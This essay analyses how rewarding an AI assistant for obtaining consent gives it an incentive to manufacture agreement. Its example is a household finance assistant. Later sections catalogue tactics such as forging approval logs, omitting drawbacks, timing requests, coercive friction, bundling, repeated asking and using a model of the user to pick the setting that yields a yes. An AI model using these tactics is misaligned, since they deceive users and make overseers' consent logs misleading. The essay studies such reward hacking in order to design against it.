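# Rewarding an AI for Respected Consent, and the Incentive to Manufacture It

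## Consent as something an AI system is rewarded for

Consent is the agreement by which a person allows someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong them, such as borrowing their car, operating on their knee or moving their savings between accounts. AI systems that act on people's behalf need it too. A designer who wants a system to respect consent can write it into the system's objective, so that the system scores higher when people agreed to what it did than when they did not. The system can then raise its score by acting only where people have freely said yes, but it may also be able to do so by influencing people until they say yes. *Manufactured consent* is agreement that a system brings about by means chosen because they yield agreement, not because they help the person judge whether to agree.

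A household AI assistant might have access to a woman's bank, card and pension accounts. It calculates that she would be about $2,000 a year better off if it used most of her cash savings to clear her card debt and merged her two old pensions into one cheaper fund. It needs her permission, but she may well refuse because she once spent a year out of work and likes to see cash in the account. Her answer may depend on how and when the assistant presents the plan, and on how much of the relevant detail it includes.

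Agents that ask for permission already exist. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents. The commercial agents tend to offer either constant permission requests or AI guardrails that users cannot always control.

### Why the reward has to cover histories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns those scores to what happens. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation, and an *optimizer* is any procedure that searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward function for it. Bob, the learning agent, receives only that function,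 and Alice may know far more about the task than he can represent.

Suppose Alice rewards the finance assistant only for the state of the accounts at the end of the year. The assistant could explain the plan and move the money once the woman agrees, or it could move the money overnight without telling her. The final balances are the same either way, so any reward based only on them is the same too. Asking even seems to have only disadvantages under this reward, since it takes time and the woman may refuse, in which case the savings stay where they are and the $2,000 never appears.

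The two cases differ in what happened along the way, so the reward has to depend on that. A *history* is the whole sequence of states, actions and human responses, and a *consent term* is the part of the reward whose value depends on whether people agreed to what the system did. In symbols, Alice might score a history $h$ by

$$U(h) = V(h) + k\,C(h)$$

where $V(h)$ is the value of the final balances, $k$ is a positive weight, and $C(h)$ is 1 if the woman agreed to the move before it happened and the assistant kept within what she agreed to. That event is *respected consent*. Without it $C(h)$ is 0. The overnight transfer now scores lower than the agreed one by exactly $k$. (Any rule can be restated as a ranking of histories in some such way, so consent is not special here.)

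Planning researchers have long worked with rewards of this kind. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, which nobody can check by looking at the patient now. The paper expresses such rewards in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what has happened and when. For instance, the formula $(f \wedge \Diamond c : r)$ gives a reward of $r$ in every state where $f$ is true and a command $c$ has come at some point before. If $c$ stands for "she said yes", then $f$ has to stand for the act of moving the money in order to reward only prior agreement. If $f$ stood for "the accounts are reorganized", an assistant that moved the money on Monday and got her agreement on Friday would collect the reward from Friday onward.

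Standard planning methods need the reward to depend on the present state alone, so Thiébaux and colleagues add to the state whatever memory the reward requires. A reward for the first achievement of a goal needs one extra bit, which records whether the goal has already been achieved. A finance assistant with a single plan also needs about one bit, to record whether the user has agreed to it. *Reward Machines* (2020) stores this memory in a small automaton that runs alongside the environment, so the same step can earn different rewards after different pasts. Such memory cannot always be avoided. Abel and colleagues proved that, in some environments, no reward based only on the current state and action can express certain orderings of trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

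Earlier work has also put norms into the objective as a separate term. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives the agent an ordinary reward function for its task and a second one that assigns a fixed punishment whenever an action violates the norms in force.

So the technical part is manageable. But the extra bit is now part of the state, and a planner works out how each available action changes the state. The model therefore includes the woman's consent, like her balances, as something the assistant's actions can change.

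### What consent does, and when it is valid

*Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) gives the example of my asking to take your car to the airport. If you consent, you release me from an obligation not to take it. Taking it may still be wrong overall, if your family badly needs the car and my trip hardly matters, but it no longer wrongs you as it would have without your consent. Similarly, the woman's consent removes one objection to moving her savings, that they are hers and she has not allowed it, but it does not make the plan a good one.

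Consent also covers only certain acts. Eyal (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, analyses it as one party's agreement to another's act under a certain description. Agreeing to "merge my two pensions" is therefore not agreeing to "do whatever raises my returns". This analysis is harder to apply to agents that carry out long tasks. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that shares the user's address with a restaurant while booking a table. The booking fails, and that restaurant already has the address before the agent reaches one the user might have preferred. A pension merger could similarly disclose the woman's details to several providers, none of whom she had in mind when she agreed.

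Agreement makes an act permissible only if it is *valid*, and the standard account has three conditions.

The person must be competent to make this kind of decision. She must also be informed, and lies about relevant matters defeat this condition, as does concealment that leaves a false impression. Lawyers have used different standards for how much a person must be told: what professionals conventionally mention, what a reasonable person would find pertinent, or what this particular person would find pertinent given her own idea of a good life. Under the last standard, the assistant has to tell the woman that the plan uses up her cash cushion, even if most customers would not care. She may also not understand what she is told, since people often misread plainly worded information.

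Finally, the agreement must be voluntary, which means it can't be coerced. Most philosophers take coercion to be roughly a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she consents. Bioethicists often also rule out "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that it clouds judgment, though Eyal reports that philosophers worry about this less.

The conditions are stricter in some cases than in others. According to Eyal, robust consent tends to matter more when the intervention is risky, has a large effect on a life or turns on contested values, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and is unsupervised. An assistant rewarded for each yes has something very like a conflict of interest, so the reward Alice added to protect consent is also a reason to hold the assistant to a stricter standard of consent.

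Valid consent also differs from anything a reward can contain. Renzo describes a dispute among philosophers about what consent is. Some hold that a person consents by forming a certain mental state, such as waiving her claim, while others hold that she must also communicate it. On both views, tapping "Approve" without that mental state is not consent. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, drew a related distinction between consent as autonomous authorization and "effective" consent, which satisfies an institution's rules. The variable $C(h)$ in Alice's formula can depend only on what her instruments record, so unless she finds a way to measure understanding and freedom, it will track taps on "Approve" rather than valid consent.

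### Asking, informing, persuading, steering, manipulating

The assistant *asks* when it states the plan and waits for an answer. It *informs* when it adds facts relevant to the decision, including those that count against the plan. It *persuades* when it offers reasons it has grounds to consider good and leaves her to weigh them. None of these necessarily undermines her consent. Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* reproduces Beauchamp and Childress's list of the elements of informed consent, which includes disclosure, recommendation of a plan, and understanding.

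*Steering* means choosing wording, order, defaults or timing for their effect on the answer, even where every statement is true. The assistant might describe the gain as $2,000 a year, because $5.50 a day sounds trivial, or raise the matter on the evening her card bill arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients choose an operation more readily when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate.

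Defenders of such "nudges" reply that some framing is unavoidable, since a doctor who gives both figures must still give one of them first. The entry answers that passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into one another, but this does not entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. This answer seems right to me for people, and it applies more strongly to an optimizer, which will not choose the order by habit or accident if one order scores better.

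*Manipulation* is harder to define. Writers usually contrast it with rational persuasion and coercion, and the main accounts describe it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each account misses some clear cases. Nagging, for example, involves no trickery, and skilful deception may involve no pressure. Kligman and Culver, whom the entry quotes, come closest to the present topic. They say influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince someone in good faith and instead tries to "procure or engineer the needed assent" by putting pressure on the manipulable parts of that person's motivation.

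Their test depends on intent, and it is unclear whether an optimizer has any. The definition of manufactured consent avoids that question because it depends on why the search selected the message, whether because it helped her judge or because it got a yes. But nobody has a formula for that difference that a designer could subtract from the reward. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* offers a guess that the available notions have no precise definition that would help in designing future AI that can talk to people without trying to manipulate their desires.

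### Yudkowsky's suspicion

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short wiki entry *User maximization* (2016) states the general worry. If a designer tells an AI to optimize a quantity that includes an interaction with the user, the designer has told the AI to optimize the user.

His example is an AI that chooses its policy to maximize the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. This sounds like a recipe for obedience. But instructions vary in difficulty, and the user decides which to give partly in response to what the AI does. Write $i$ for an instruction and $\pi$ for a policy. The AI is maximizing

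$$\sum_i P(i \mid \pi)\; P(\text{success} \mid i, \pi)$$

The right-hand factor measures the AI's competence at the task, while the left-hand factor depends on which instructions the user gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI succeeds at hard instructions 40% of the time and at easy ones 99% of the time, and that an uninfluenced user gives each kind equally often. Its success rate is then about 70%. If it can discourage the user so that only one instruction in ten is hard, the rate rises to about 93% without the AI becoming better at anything. Yudkowsky attributes the problem to treating the instructions as a variable inside the formula when they should have been a constant outside it. If $i$ is fixed in advance, the left-hand factor disappears and only competence can raise the score.

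Yudkowsky's companion entry, *User manipulation*, argues more generally that when an AI's goal depends on steps that involve its users or programmers, the AI has by default an instrumental incentive to optimize those people too.

Suppose the finance assistant earns 10 points when the user agrees to a reorganization and 0 when she refuses and it obeys. If its request mentions that she would lose her cash cushion, she agrees half the time, for an average of 5 points. If the request omits this, she agrees 80% of the time, for an average of 8. The assistant never moves the money without permission in either case, so the extra 3 points come entirely from her agreeing more often.

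An agent's behavior affects whether people grant it permissions in practice. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users become significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, how closely people monitored an agent varied with their trust in it and with time and fatigue. An agent could therefore get more permissions by making fewer mistakes, which would be welcome, or by hiding its mistakes and asking when people are tired. Requiring that the system not affect the answer is too crude a remedy, because a better plan, honestly explained, should get more agreement than a worse one.

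I think Yudkowsky's argument is correct as far as it goes: an optimizer has no reason to ignore a route to a higher score unless something in the objective or the design closes that route. The argument concerns what an objective favours. It comes with no experiment, and it does not establish that a particular assistant will find the slanted request or that slanting will raise its score on balance. It also leaves open whether every way of writing consent into a reward makes the person's answer a quantity to increase. The problem is harder still if the system can change what the person wants as well as what she says.

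Alice wanted her consent term to govern what the assistant does with the accounts once the woman has answered. The term may also affect how the assistant gets that answer. We can test any such term by asking whether an assistant that maximizes it would ever choose its words, timing or omissions because they make a yes more likely, even though they don't help the person judge whether to agree. If it would, the term gives the assistant a reason to produce agreement, not only to heed it.

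## How the form of the reward term changes the incentive

Alice can write consent into the finance assistant's reward in several ways. She can give a *consent bonus* for each act that has the woman's agreement, impose a *violation penalty* for each act that lacks it, or do both. She can also forbid acts without consent altogether, or score the assistant by the share of its acts that had consent. Some of these designs give the assistant much more reason than others to try to influence the woman's answer. A model of a single request shows the differences, using numbers invented for illustration.

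### A model of one request

Suppose that reorganizing the accounts earns the assistant $v$ points from the rest of its reward, before consent comes into it. If it goes ahead after a yes, it also collects a bonus of $b$, so the act earns $v+b$ in all. If it goes ahead after a no, it pays a penalty of $f$, and the act earns $v-f$. Leaving the accounts alone earns nothing. (The weight on consent in Alice's earlier formula had the letter $k$. Here it is $b$, and $k$ stands for a cost.)

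The assistant hears the woman's answer before it acts, so it can always choose to do nothing and get 0. It therefore gets the larger of $v+b$ and 0 after a yes, and the larger of $v-f$ and 0 after a no. The difference between these two amounts is the *stake*, which is what the woman's yes is worth to the assistant.

If the assistant simply asks, she says yes with probability $p$. For $k$ points' worth of effort or delay, it can raise that probability to $q$, perhaps by waiting until the evening her card bill arrives. The effort matters only when it turns a no into a yes. That happens with probability $q-p$, and each time it happens the assistant gains the stake. The expected gain from influence is therefore

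$$G = (q-p)\,\bigl[\max(v+b,\,0)-\max(v-f,\,0)\bigr]-k$$

and influence pays whenever $G$ is above zero. The slanted request from earlier, with a stake of 10 points and no cost, gains (0.8 − 0.5) × 10 = 3 points.

### Bonuses, penalties and bans

Suppose the reorganization is worth 10 points, and influence subtracts 1 point and raises the chance of a yes from 0.4 to 0.9. Influence then changes the answer half the time, so $G$ is half the stake minus 1. The last column repeats the calculation for a useless act that loses 2 points by itself.

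| Consent term | Reward after a yes | Reward after a no | Acts after a no? | $G$ | $G$ for a useless act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| Bonus of 5 | 15 | 10 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 4 | 10 | 6 | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| Penalty of 20 | 10 | 0 | No | 4 | −1 |
| Bonus of 5 and penalty of 20 | 15 | 0 | No | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Ban on acting without consent | 10 | 0 | No | 4 | −1 |

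Without a consent term, the assistant has no reason to influence the woman, because it moves the money whatever she answers. With only the bonus, it can still earn 10 points by going ahead after a refusal, so it overrides her and misses only the extra 5. The penalty of 4 is also too small to stop it from overriding her. In both cases $G$ is low because the assistant loses few points when she refuses, so the low value doesn't count in favor of either design.

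If an assistant overrides refusals, Alice's obvious response is to raise the penalty. Raising it from 4 to 8 increases $G$ from 1 to 3, and raising it to 10 increases $G$ to 4. A larger penalty or a ban on overriding keeps $G$ at 4, because the assistant then obeys refusals and loses the full 10 points with each one.

So a penalty has two effects that Alice cannot easily separate. It makes the assistant obey a refusal, which makes consent worth more to the assistant. With these numbers, the assistant gains from influence whenever the stake is above 2 points, and obeying a refusal here means giving up 10. A penalty alone could give Alice both obedience and no incentive for influence only when the act is worth 2 points or less to the assistant.

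Alice's log may also mislead her. Under the penalty of 4, an assistant that asks without waiting acts without consent 60% of the time. If it waits for the card bill before asking, the rate falls to 10%. The log would show five-sixths fewer violations, and Alice might well conclude that the penalty was working, although only the timing of the assistant's request had changed.

A ban can still be justified, because $G$ measures only the reason to influence an answer, and overriding a refusal is a separate wrong that may be worse. If the woman is hard to influence, so that $q$ is barely above $p$, a ban protects her fully and gives the AI almost no reason to influence her answer. The ban protects her less if she is easier to influence.

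Adding the bonus to a sufficient penalty looks harder to justify. With a penalty of 20, the assistant already obeys every refusal, so the bonus adds no restraint, but it raises $G$ from 4 to 6.5. The bonus also isn't needed to get the assistant to ask, because an assistant facing a large penalty already has to ask before it can do anything useful. The bonus makes it ask more often only about acts that otherwise weren't worth asking about.

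### Consent to pointless acts

Suppose the assistant could, for a small fee, move $50 between two savings accounts that pay the same interest. The transfer helps nobody and loses 2 points. Under a penalty or a ban, the assistant has no reason to propose it, since acting on her consent would only lower its score. The bonus of 5 gives it a reason, because the transfer with consent earns a net 3 points.

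The assistant can gain from this without using influence. If the woman agrees to 40% of plain requests, each proposal of a pointless transfer earns 1.2 points on average. Ten of them earn 12, the same as one plain request for the real reorganization under the same bonus. Influence raises the average for each pointless proposal to 1.7 points, and the reward doesn't limit how many proposals the assistant makes.

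A smaller bonus reduces the problem without removing it. A bonus of $b$ makes any act that loses less than $b$ points worth doing with consent. With a bonus of 1, the $50 transfer would no longer be worth doing, but an equally pointless transfer that loses less than 1 point would be. A penalty of any size can't have this effect, because it can lower the score of an act done without consent but never raises the score of a consented act above what the act is worth by itself.

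Alice might try to avoid the difficulty by rewarding the *share* of acts that had consent, which is how businesses often track it. Suppose the assistant has done ten things and had consent for eight of them, or 80%. If it then gets permission for ten trivial transfers, it has consent for 18 acts out of 20, or 90%. Genuine agreement to one of the two violations would have raised the share by the same amount. Another 180 trivial transfers would bring it to 99%, with both violations still on the record. A penalty for each violation would still apply to both, however many other acts the assistant performed.

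Unlike the bonus, the share can't rise above 100%, so an assistant with a clean record gains nothing by padding it with more consents. But the share creates a new problem if Alice counts yeses per request instead of consented acts per act. A useful proposal with an even chance of approval would then lower an 80% record to about 77% on average. The assistant would score higher by asking about $50 transfers and not mentioning the pension merger.

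Theories on which a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied face a similar difficulty. Hemmerich (2023) argues in *Trivially Satisfied Desires* that these theories need a principle for adding desires up, and that trivially satisfied desires pose a problem for them. Consent terms need such a principle too. Alice could weight each consent by how much the act matters to the woman, but somebody would have to supply the weights, and the assistant would have reason to seek consent to whatever acts they overrate.

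### When influence does not pay

The formula also gives the conditions under which the incentive disappears. Influence earns nothing if it cannot move the answer, and it isn't worth the trouble if its cost exceeds the stake multiplied by the probability it adds. There is also no incentive when the stake is zero. That happens when the act isn't worth doing even with consent, or when the assistant would get the same reward whatever the answer. (A credit for leaving an act undone after a refusal would shrink the stake as well, since a no would then earn something.)

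The stake can come from something other than the consent term. If the woman's bank releases money only with her fingerprint, the assistant needs her yes to earn its 10 points, even under a reward with no consent term. The stake is then 10, as it is under a ban. Alice therefore can't remove the incentive just by deleting the consent term, because permission is useful to an assistant whenever it needs that permission to do something valuable.

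$G$ also does not distinguish honest information from manipulation. Suppose that, under the ban, a full explanation of the plan would raise the chance of a yes from 0.4 to 0.6, a slanted one would raise it to 0.9, and giving either would subtract 1 point. The full explanation would then gain 1 point overall and the slanted one 4. If the woman were suspicious of sales talk and the two probabilities were swapped, the full explanation would be better by the same 3 points. The assistant's preference depends entirely on these numbers, and neither $q$ nor $k$ measures whether the woman understood the plan.

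The cost term $k$ is the most promising place to look for a difference. It should include the loss to the assistant if she later discovers the slant and refuses its next few requests. If discovery loses the assistant 10 points, a 30% chance of it adds 3 to $k$ and reduces the gain from the slanted message to 1, the same as for the full explanation. At 50%, the slanted message produces a net loss of 1 point. The full explanation carries no such risk, or much less of it. However, this only deters influence that she is likely to notice and resent, and she may never find out that the assistant picked a favorable evening to ask.

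### Promises made in order to keep them

Moral philosophers have studied a case similar to the consent bonus. Making a promise, like getting consent, changes what someone may do. If keeping a promise is also good in itself, people have a reason to make promises just so they can keep them.

Smith's *A Paradox of Promising* (1997) describes a university dean, Baker, who can fund one temporary teaching post. The Classics department would run a fair search and hire her cousin, but other departments need the post more. Baker promises the post to Classics and then keeps her word. Lin's *Promising to Do Wrong* assigns values to a version in which History needs the post most. Funding Classics is worth 8 and funding History 10. Keeping a promise adds 5, and breaking one subtracts 5.

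If Baker makes no promise, she should fund History. If she promises the post to Classics, the value of funding Classics rises to 13 and the value of funding History falls to 5. So the best option open to her at the start is to make the promise and keep it. Her promise alone has turned a favor to her cousin into what she morally ought to do.

Smith calls this the "bootstrapping" problem. Her numbers change more, from 2 against 8 before the promise to 12 against −2 after it. She gets them by scoring whole sequences, such as making a promise and then keeping it, instead of each act separately. Alice took the same step when she moved from scoring balances to scoring histories. Smith thinks the step is right, but it also lets the value of keeping a promise count as a reason for making it.

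The result is still odd when it does no harm. Smith considers a variant in which Baker could also promise the post to the neediest department. If keeping promises has positive value, Baker ought to make that promise and keep it, even though she could just give the department the money. The promise is as pointless as consent to the $50 transfer, and the same kind of bonus creates the incentive to make it.

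Smith does accept promises that bring a separate benefit. A dean may promise the chemistry department three posts that other departments need more, because the promise helps the university attract an excellent new head for the department. A request for consent can also bring a separate benefit, for example by leading the woman to look at her pension statements for the first time in years. But a reward could count that benefit directly, without also rewarding her consent.

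Smith proposes giving no value to keeping a promise and a negative value to breaking one. On Lin's numbers, promising the post to Classics and delivering it is then worth 8, promising it to Classics but funding History is worth 5, and funding History without a promise is still worth 10, the highest of the three. Smith adds that the opposite approach fails, because if keeping a promise adds 5 and breaking one subtracts nothing, promising the post to Classics and delivering it is still worth 13, more than funding History.

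She supports this asymmetry with ordinary cases. If a lifeguard promises a child's mother that she will do everything she can to save the child, doing so is no better than it would have been without the promise, but giving up early is worse. People avoid making promises they might break, but they don't promise to go shopping on Saturday just because they were going anyway.

Lin replies with a similar everyday case. Sandra promises her secretary that she will buy groceries on Saturday, but mixes up the day and goes on Sunday. This has hardly any effect on anyone, and the world seems no worse for it. Lin argues that if keeping a promise has no value because it makes the world no better, then breaking one here should have no disvalue either. That is a fair objection to Smith's reasons for the asymmetry. But Lin accepts that Smith's scheme always prevents Baker's maneuver, and the effect on conduct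 may matter more to a designer than the rationale.

Smaller values don't solve the problem in general. With values of 0.5 for keeping and −0.5 for breaking, funding History stays ahead in Baker's case. Lin points out that this is luck, because the problem would return if the departments were more closely matched. The same is true of Alice's small bonus.

Lin attributes another proposal to Earl Conee, which attaches the value to motives. Baker's promise then counts against her because she made it to help her cousin. In a reward, the equivalent would be a penalty for manipulation. Lin objects that motives shouldn't change what a person has reason to do. A dean who promises money to the neediest department only because it will hire his niece has still picked the right department. Likewise, if an assistant explained a plan fully and fairly only because full explanations get consent more often,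 the woman would still be well informed.

Lin's own view distinguishes how strongly a reason permits an act from how strongly it requires one, and says that a promise increases only the second. After her promise, Baker has no permissible option left, which seems fitting for someone who should not have promised. This distinction is hard to copy in a reward function, which gives each history a single number.

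Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises*, raises a related dilemma for utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever produces the most well-being. He thinks the best utilitarian explanation of why promises bind is that they provide assurance. But assurance is often worth creating. Suppose Cecilia, a town councillor, ought to run for mayor against a corrupt rival. If she also promises to run, her supporters worry less and she is less likely to back out, so it is better to promise and run than just to run. Utilitarians must therefore either demand far more promises than anyone thinks we owe or give up the explanation, and with it their account of why people should keep promises at all.

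Cholbi argues that utilitarians may not avoid the problem by recognizing goods besides well-being, because a theory that counts promise-keeping as one of those goods may require even more promises. In Alice's case, the equivalent would be a bonus for consent on top of whatever good the consent already does.

### Where consent differs from promising

Alice may seem to face Cholbi's choice. If she rewards consent, her assistant sends her many requests, and if she ignores consent, it moves money overnight without asking. Smith's asymmetry looks like a way out, and part of it applies here. Penalizing violations without giving a bonus for consent removes the assistant's reason to collect consent to pointless acts, just as it removes Baker's reason to promise.

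A penalty for acting without consent doesn't remove the reason to win consent to acts that are valuable to the assistant, because consent releases the one who receives it, whereas a promise binds the one who makes it. Before Baker promises anything, she can fund History for the full 10 points. Under Smith's scheme, a promise to Classics would lower that option to 5 and raise no other option's score, so she has no reason to make it. The assistant's values are asymmetric in the same way, but under a penalty of 20, moving the savings scores −10 without the woman's consent and +10 with it. The assistant therefore does best to obtain her consent.

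Another difference is that Baker can make a promise alone, while consent has to come from someone else. Smith sets aside cases in which one person's act makes another person's act permissible, because involving two agents leaves less room for abuse. Consent is such a case, and the woman's independent judgment is the safeguard. If the assistant could bring her chance of agreeing close to 1, she would still be the one who tapped "Approve", but the assistant would be nearly as free as Baker to make its own act permissible. But invalid consent doesn't release anyone from a duty, so the standard conditions for valid consent could stop some of the abuse if somebody can check whether they hold.

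Extra consents also burden the person who gives them. Cholbi draws on David Owens, who holds that a promise gives another person a veto over one's actions, and that people can reasonably prefer not to give such vetoes away. The woman starts with a veto over her accounts. Each time she says yes, she gives up a little of it, along with some of her time and attention. When the act is pointless, her consent is at best neutral for her, but a consent bonus still gives it a positive value.

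### Preferences created in order to satisfy them

The same question comes up about preferences. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues for what he calls antifrustrationism, the view that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. On this view, an advertiser who makes a man want a sports car and then gives him one has done him no good. Antifrustrationism has drawn much criticism, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, highlights replies by Arrhenius, Ryberg, Danielsson and Holtug.

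If consent is like this, an act with consent is no better, as far as consent goes, than no act at all, and only a violation should affect the score. That again favors a penalty over a bonus. But Fehige compares having a preference with having none, and the woman already prefers to keep her savings in cash. The assistant can leave them alone, or it can first get her to want the merger and then carry it out. Neither course leaves her with a frustrated preference at the end, so simply counting frustrated preferences ranks them equally, and the 10 points for the reorganization make changing her mind the higher-scoring choice.

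The value of consent also depends on how it came about, while the value of satisfying a desire, on most accounts, does not. A man who wants a car because of advertising still wants it, and he may enjoy it. But if a woman says yes because she was deceived, her consent is not valid, even if she is happy with it afterwards.

*Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick, 2014) explains more generally why promises and new people raise the same puzzle. Most of us think there is a strong reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create someone just because she would be happy. Similarly, if you promise to walk my dog, you have a reason to walk it, but the fact that you would keep the promise is no reason to make it. Frick argues that this is because certain standards apply only once something has happened. For example, a climber on Everest needs a working oxygen mask, so she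 has a reason not to climb without one, but having one doesn't give her a reason to climb.

Frick expresses conditional standards as reasons to make a whole conditional true, such as a reason to make it true that if I create a person, I give her a life worth living. I can comply by creating nobody. *Against Conditional Beneficence* suggests a simpler reading for promises, in which breaking them is bad and keeping them is neutral. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticize Frick's account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, though they consider it better than earlier accounts.

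The corresponding standard gives the assistant a reason to make sure that if it moves the money, it has the woman's consent. This is close to what a violation penalty expresses, and it explains why collecting consent to pointless transfers achieves nothing. The assistant can comply either by leaving the money where it is or by getting her to say yes.

Frick adds a rule by which a standard like this can yield a firm reason not to act. If the agent cannot make the second half of the conditional true, it has a reason not to make the first half true. A couple who know that any child of theirs would have an irredeemably miserable life therefore have a reason not to conceive one. By the same rule, the assistant should leave the money alone if it cannot obtain the woman's consent. When the assistant can change her answer, the rule does not apply, and the standard by itself gives it no reason to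 accept her first refusal instead of trying to get her to agree.

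## Ways a system can produce agreement, and whether tests of valid consent exclude them

An assistant that does not accept a first refusal has many ways to get a different answer. Alice could try to address them all by changing her reward so that $C(h)$ is 1 only when the woman's consent was valid, meaning that she was competent, informed and free to refuse. How much this achieves depends on what the assistant can do, because some ways of getting a yes violate none of these conditions.

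### Forged, forced and bundled agreement

The crudest method is to falsify the record of agreement. The assistant could add "customer agreed by phone" to the log, change a no to a yes, or have another program tap "Approve". Alice's formula depends on the log, so $C(h)$ is 1 even though the woman has not agreed. The conditions of valid consent don't apply, because there is no consent to assess.

The assistant can also forge agreement more subtly, by recording agreement it has only predicted. For example, the woman approved a similar plan last year, so the assistant notes that she approves this one. Renzo discusses a case from Mollie Gerver in which a hurricane threatens a porch while its owner is abroad. The owner's neighbor Katya can prop it up only by entering his property, and she infers that he would want her to. Renzo thinks that going in may well be permissible, but he denies that she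 has the owner's consent. If the owner had decided on a whim to keep everyone out, Katya would have drawn the same inference and done the same thing, so her conduct does not respond to his decision. Renzo would say this even if inferring people's decisions were more accurate in the long run than waiting for signs of them, because he thinks autonomy is primarily something to respect, not promote. This is awkward for Alice, since a reward gives the assistant a quantity to promote.

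The assistant can also make refusal less attractive. If it stops paying the woman's bills until she accepts the plan, her yes comes before the transfer and the consent term counts it, but the threat plainly breaks the voluntariness condition. Milder pressure is harder to classify. Refusing might take eleven screens while accepting takes one tap, which nobody would call a serious threat. Or the assistant could let a good savings rate expire without mentioning the deadline, so that keeping the cash becomes a worse option.

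On Renzo's view, a hard choice does not invalidate consent merely because the person receiving the consent caused the choice. If a thief accidentally injures you, and you let him amputate your finger because you would otherwise lose the hand, your consent is valid. It would be invalid if he had created the choice to control your decision. So the expired savings rate counts against the woman's consent if the assistant let it lapse to get her to agree, but not if it overlooked the deadline, and the log would look the same in both cases.

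Sometimes the pressure to consent comes from someone other than the person who receives the consent. *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch, 2024) starts with two cases. In the first, Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy unless Goodguy pays him, and Goodguy pays. In the second, Badguy threatens Goodguy, who hires Bodyguard for protection. Goodguy pays because of a threat in both cases, but only Bodyguard is entitled to the money.

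Enoch explains the difference by saying that people always consent to one thing rather than another. Goodguy agreed to pay Badguy rather than be beaten, but he never agreed to pay rather than keep his money and be left alone, which is what Badguy owed him. Bodyguard owed him no free protection, so the relevant alternative to paying Bodyguard's fee is going unprotected, and Goodguy did agree to pay rather than go unprotected. The validity of consent therefore depends on which options the consenter had a right to, and against whom. If Bodyguard is secretly working with Badguy, Goodguy has a right against both of them to be left alone, and his consent to the fee is invalid. Kiener (2021) also considers the recipient's role, arguing that coercion by a third party invalidates consent that the recipient "obtained by" it, but not consent it "merely motivated".

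Suppose the woman's bank adds a $30 monthly fee to cash accounts. She can validly accept the plan to avoid the fee if the assistant had nothing to do with it, but not if the assistant moved her into that account because the fee was coming. Enoch adds a case in which Badguy orders Goodguy, under threat, to pay a bystander. A bystander who knows about the threat could hold the money until the danger has passed and then return it, and Goodguy is entitled to that. By the same reasoning, an assistant that knows how to get the fee waived and keeps quiet cannot rely on her agreement, even though it has threatened nobody.

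Bundling brings many acts under one agreement. The assistant asks once, at sign-up, for permission to "manage my accounts to improve returns", and every later transfer counts as an act with consent. With a bonus of 5 points per act, forty transfers would earn 200 points. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, traces this habit to the doctrine of "notice and choice", which Alan Westin established in 1967. Under this doctrine, people are told what will be done with their information and asked to agree, as with software licences and website tracking notices. Singh objects that users cannot foresee how others will combine and share their data, and that they accept whatever terms they are shown because the terms are complicated and non-negotiable. Sign-up agreement of this kind fails the information condition.

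Tests for competence, information and threats may not exclude a smaller bundle. Suppose the woman values clearing her card debt at 8 and the pension merger at -3. The assistant offers them only as a pair and explains both fully, and she accepts. She is competent, informed and under no threat. Enoch's comparison can still be used to identify the fault, because she agreed to the pair rather than nothing, but not to the pair rather than the debt payment alone. If an assistant that works for her owes her the option of the debt payment alone, her consent does not cover the merger.

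### Agreement that breaks no condition

Repeated asking is hard to judge because each request may be faultless on its own. Suppose the woman agrees to one plain request in five, depending on her mood and the day's news, and each answer is independent of the others. Ten requests then produce at least one yes with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The consent term counts a yes and gives no weight to the refusals. At some point repeated asking becomes pressure that undermines her freedom to refuse. Nobody can say whether that happens at the fourth request or the ninth, but Alice could simply limit the system to one request a month.

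An assistant that can predict her answers does not need ten requests. It can try them all on its model of her and send only the one that works, and the log will show a single polite question and a single yes. Call a combination of day, wording and order of topics a *setting* $s$, and let $a(s)$ be 1 if she would agree in that setting and 0 if she would not. An assistant that picks a setting at random gets a yes as often as the average of $a(s)$. An assistant with perfect prediction gets

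$$\max_{s}\, a(s)$$

which is 1 if there is even one available setting in which she would agree.

That setting need not involve a lie or threat. The woman keeps cash because she was once out of work, so the assistant might ask on the day her employer announces record profits and her job feels safe. It explains the whole plan, including that she would lose her cash reserve. She understands it, could easily refuse, and says yes. The assistant may also be able to choose whom to ask. If she and her sister share a savings account and either can authorize a transfer, it can ask whichever sister it expects to agree, and that sister may also be competent, informed and free to refuse.

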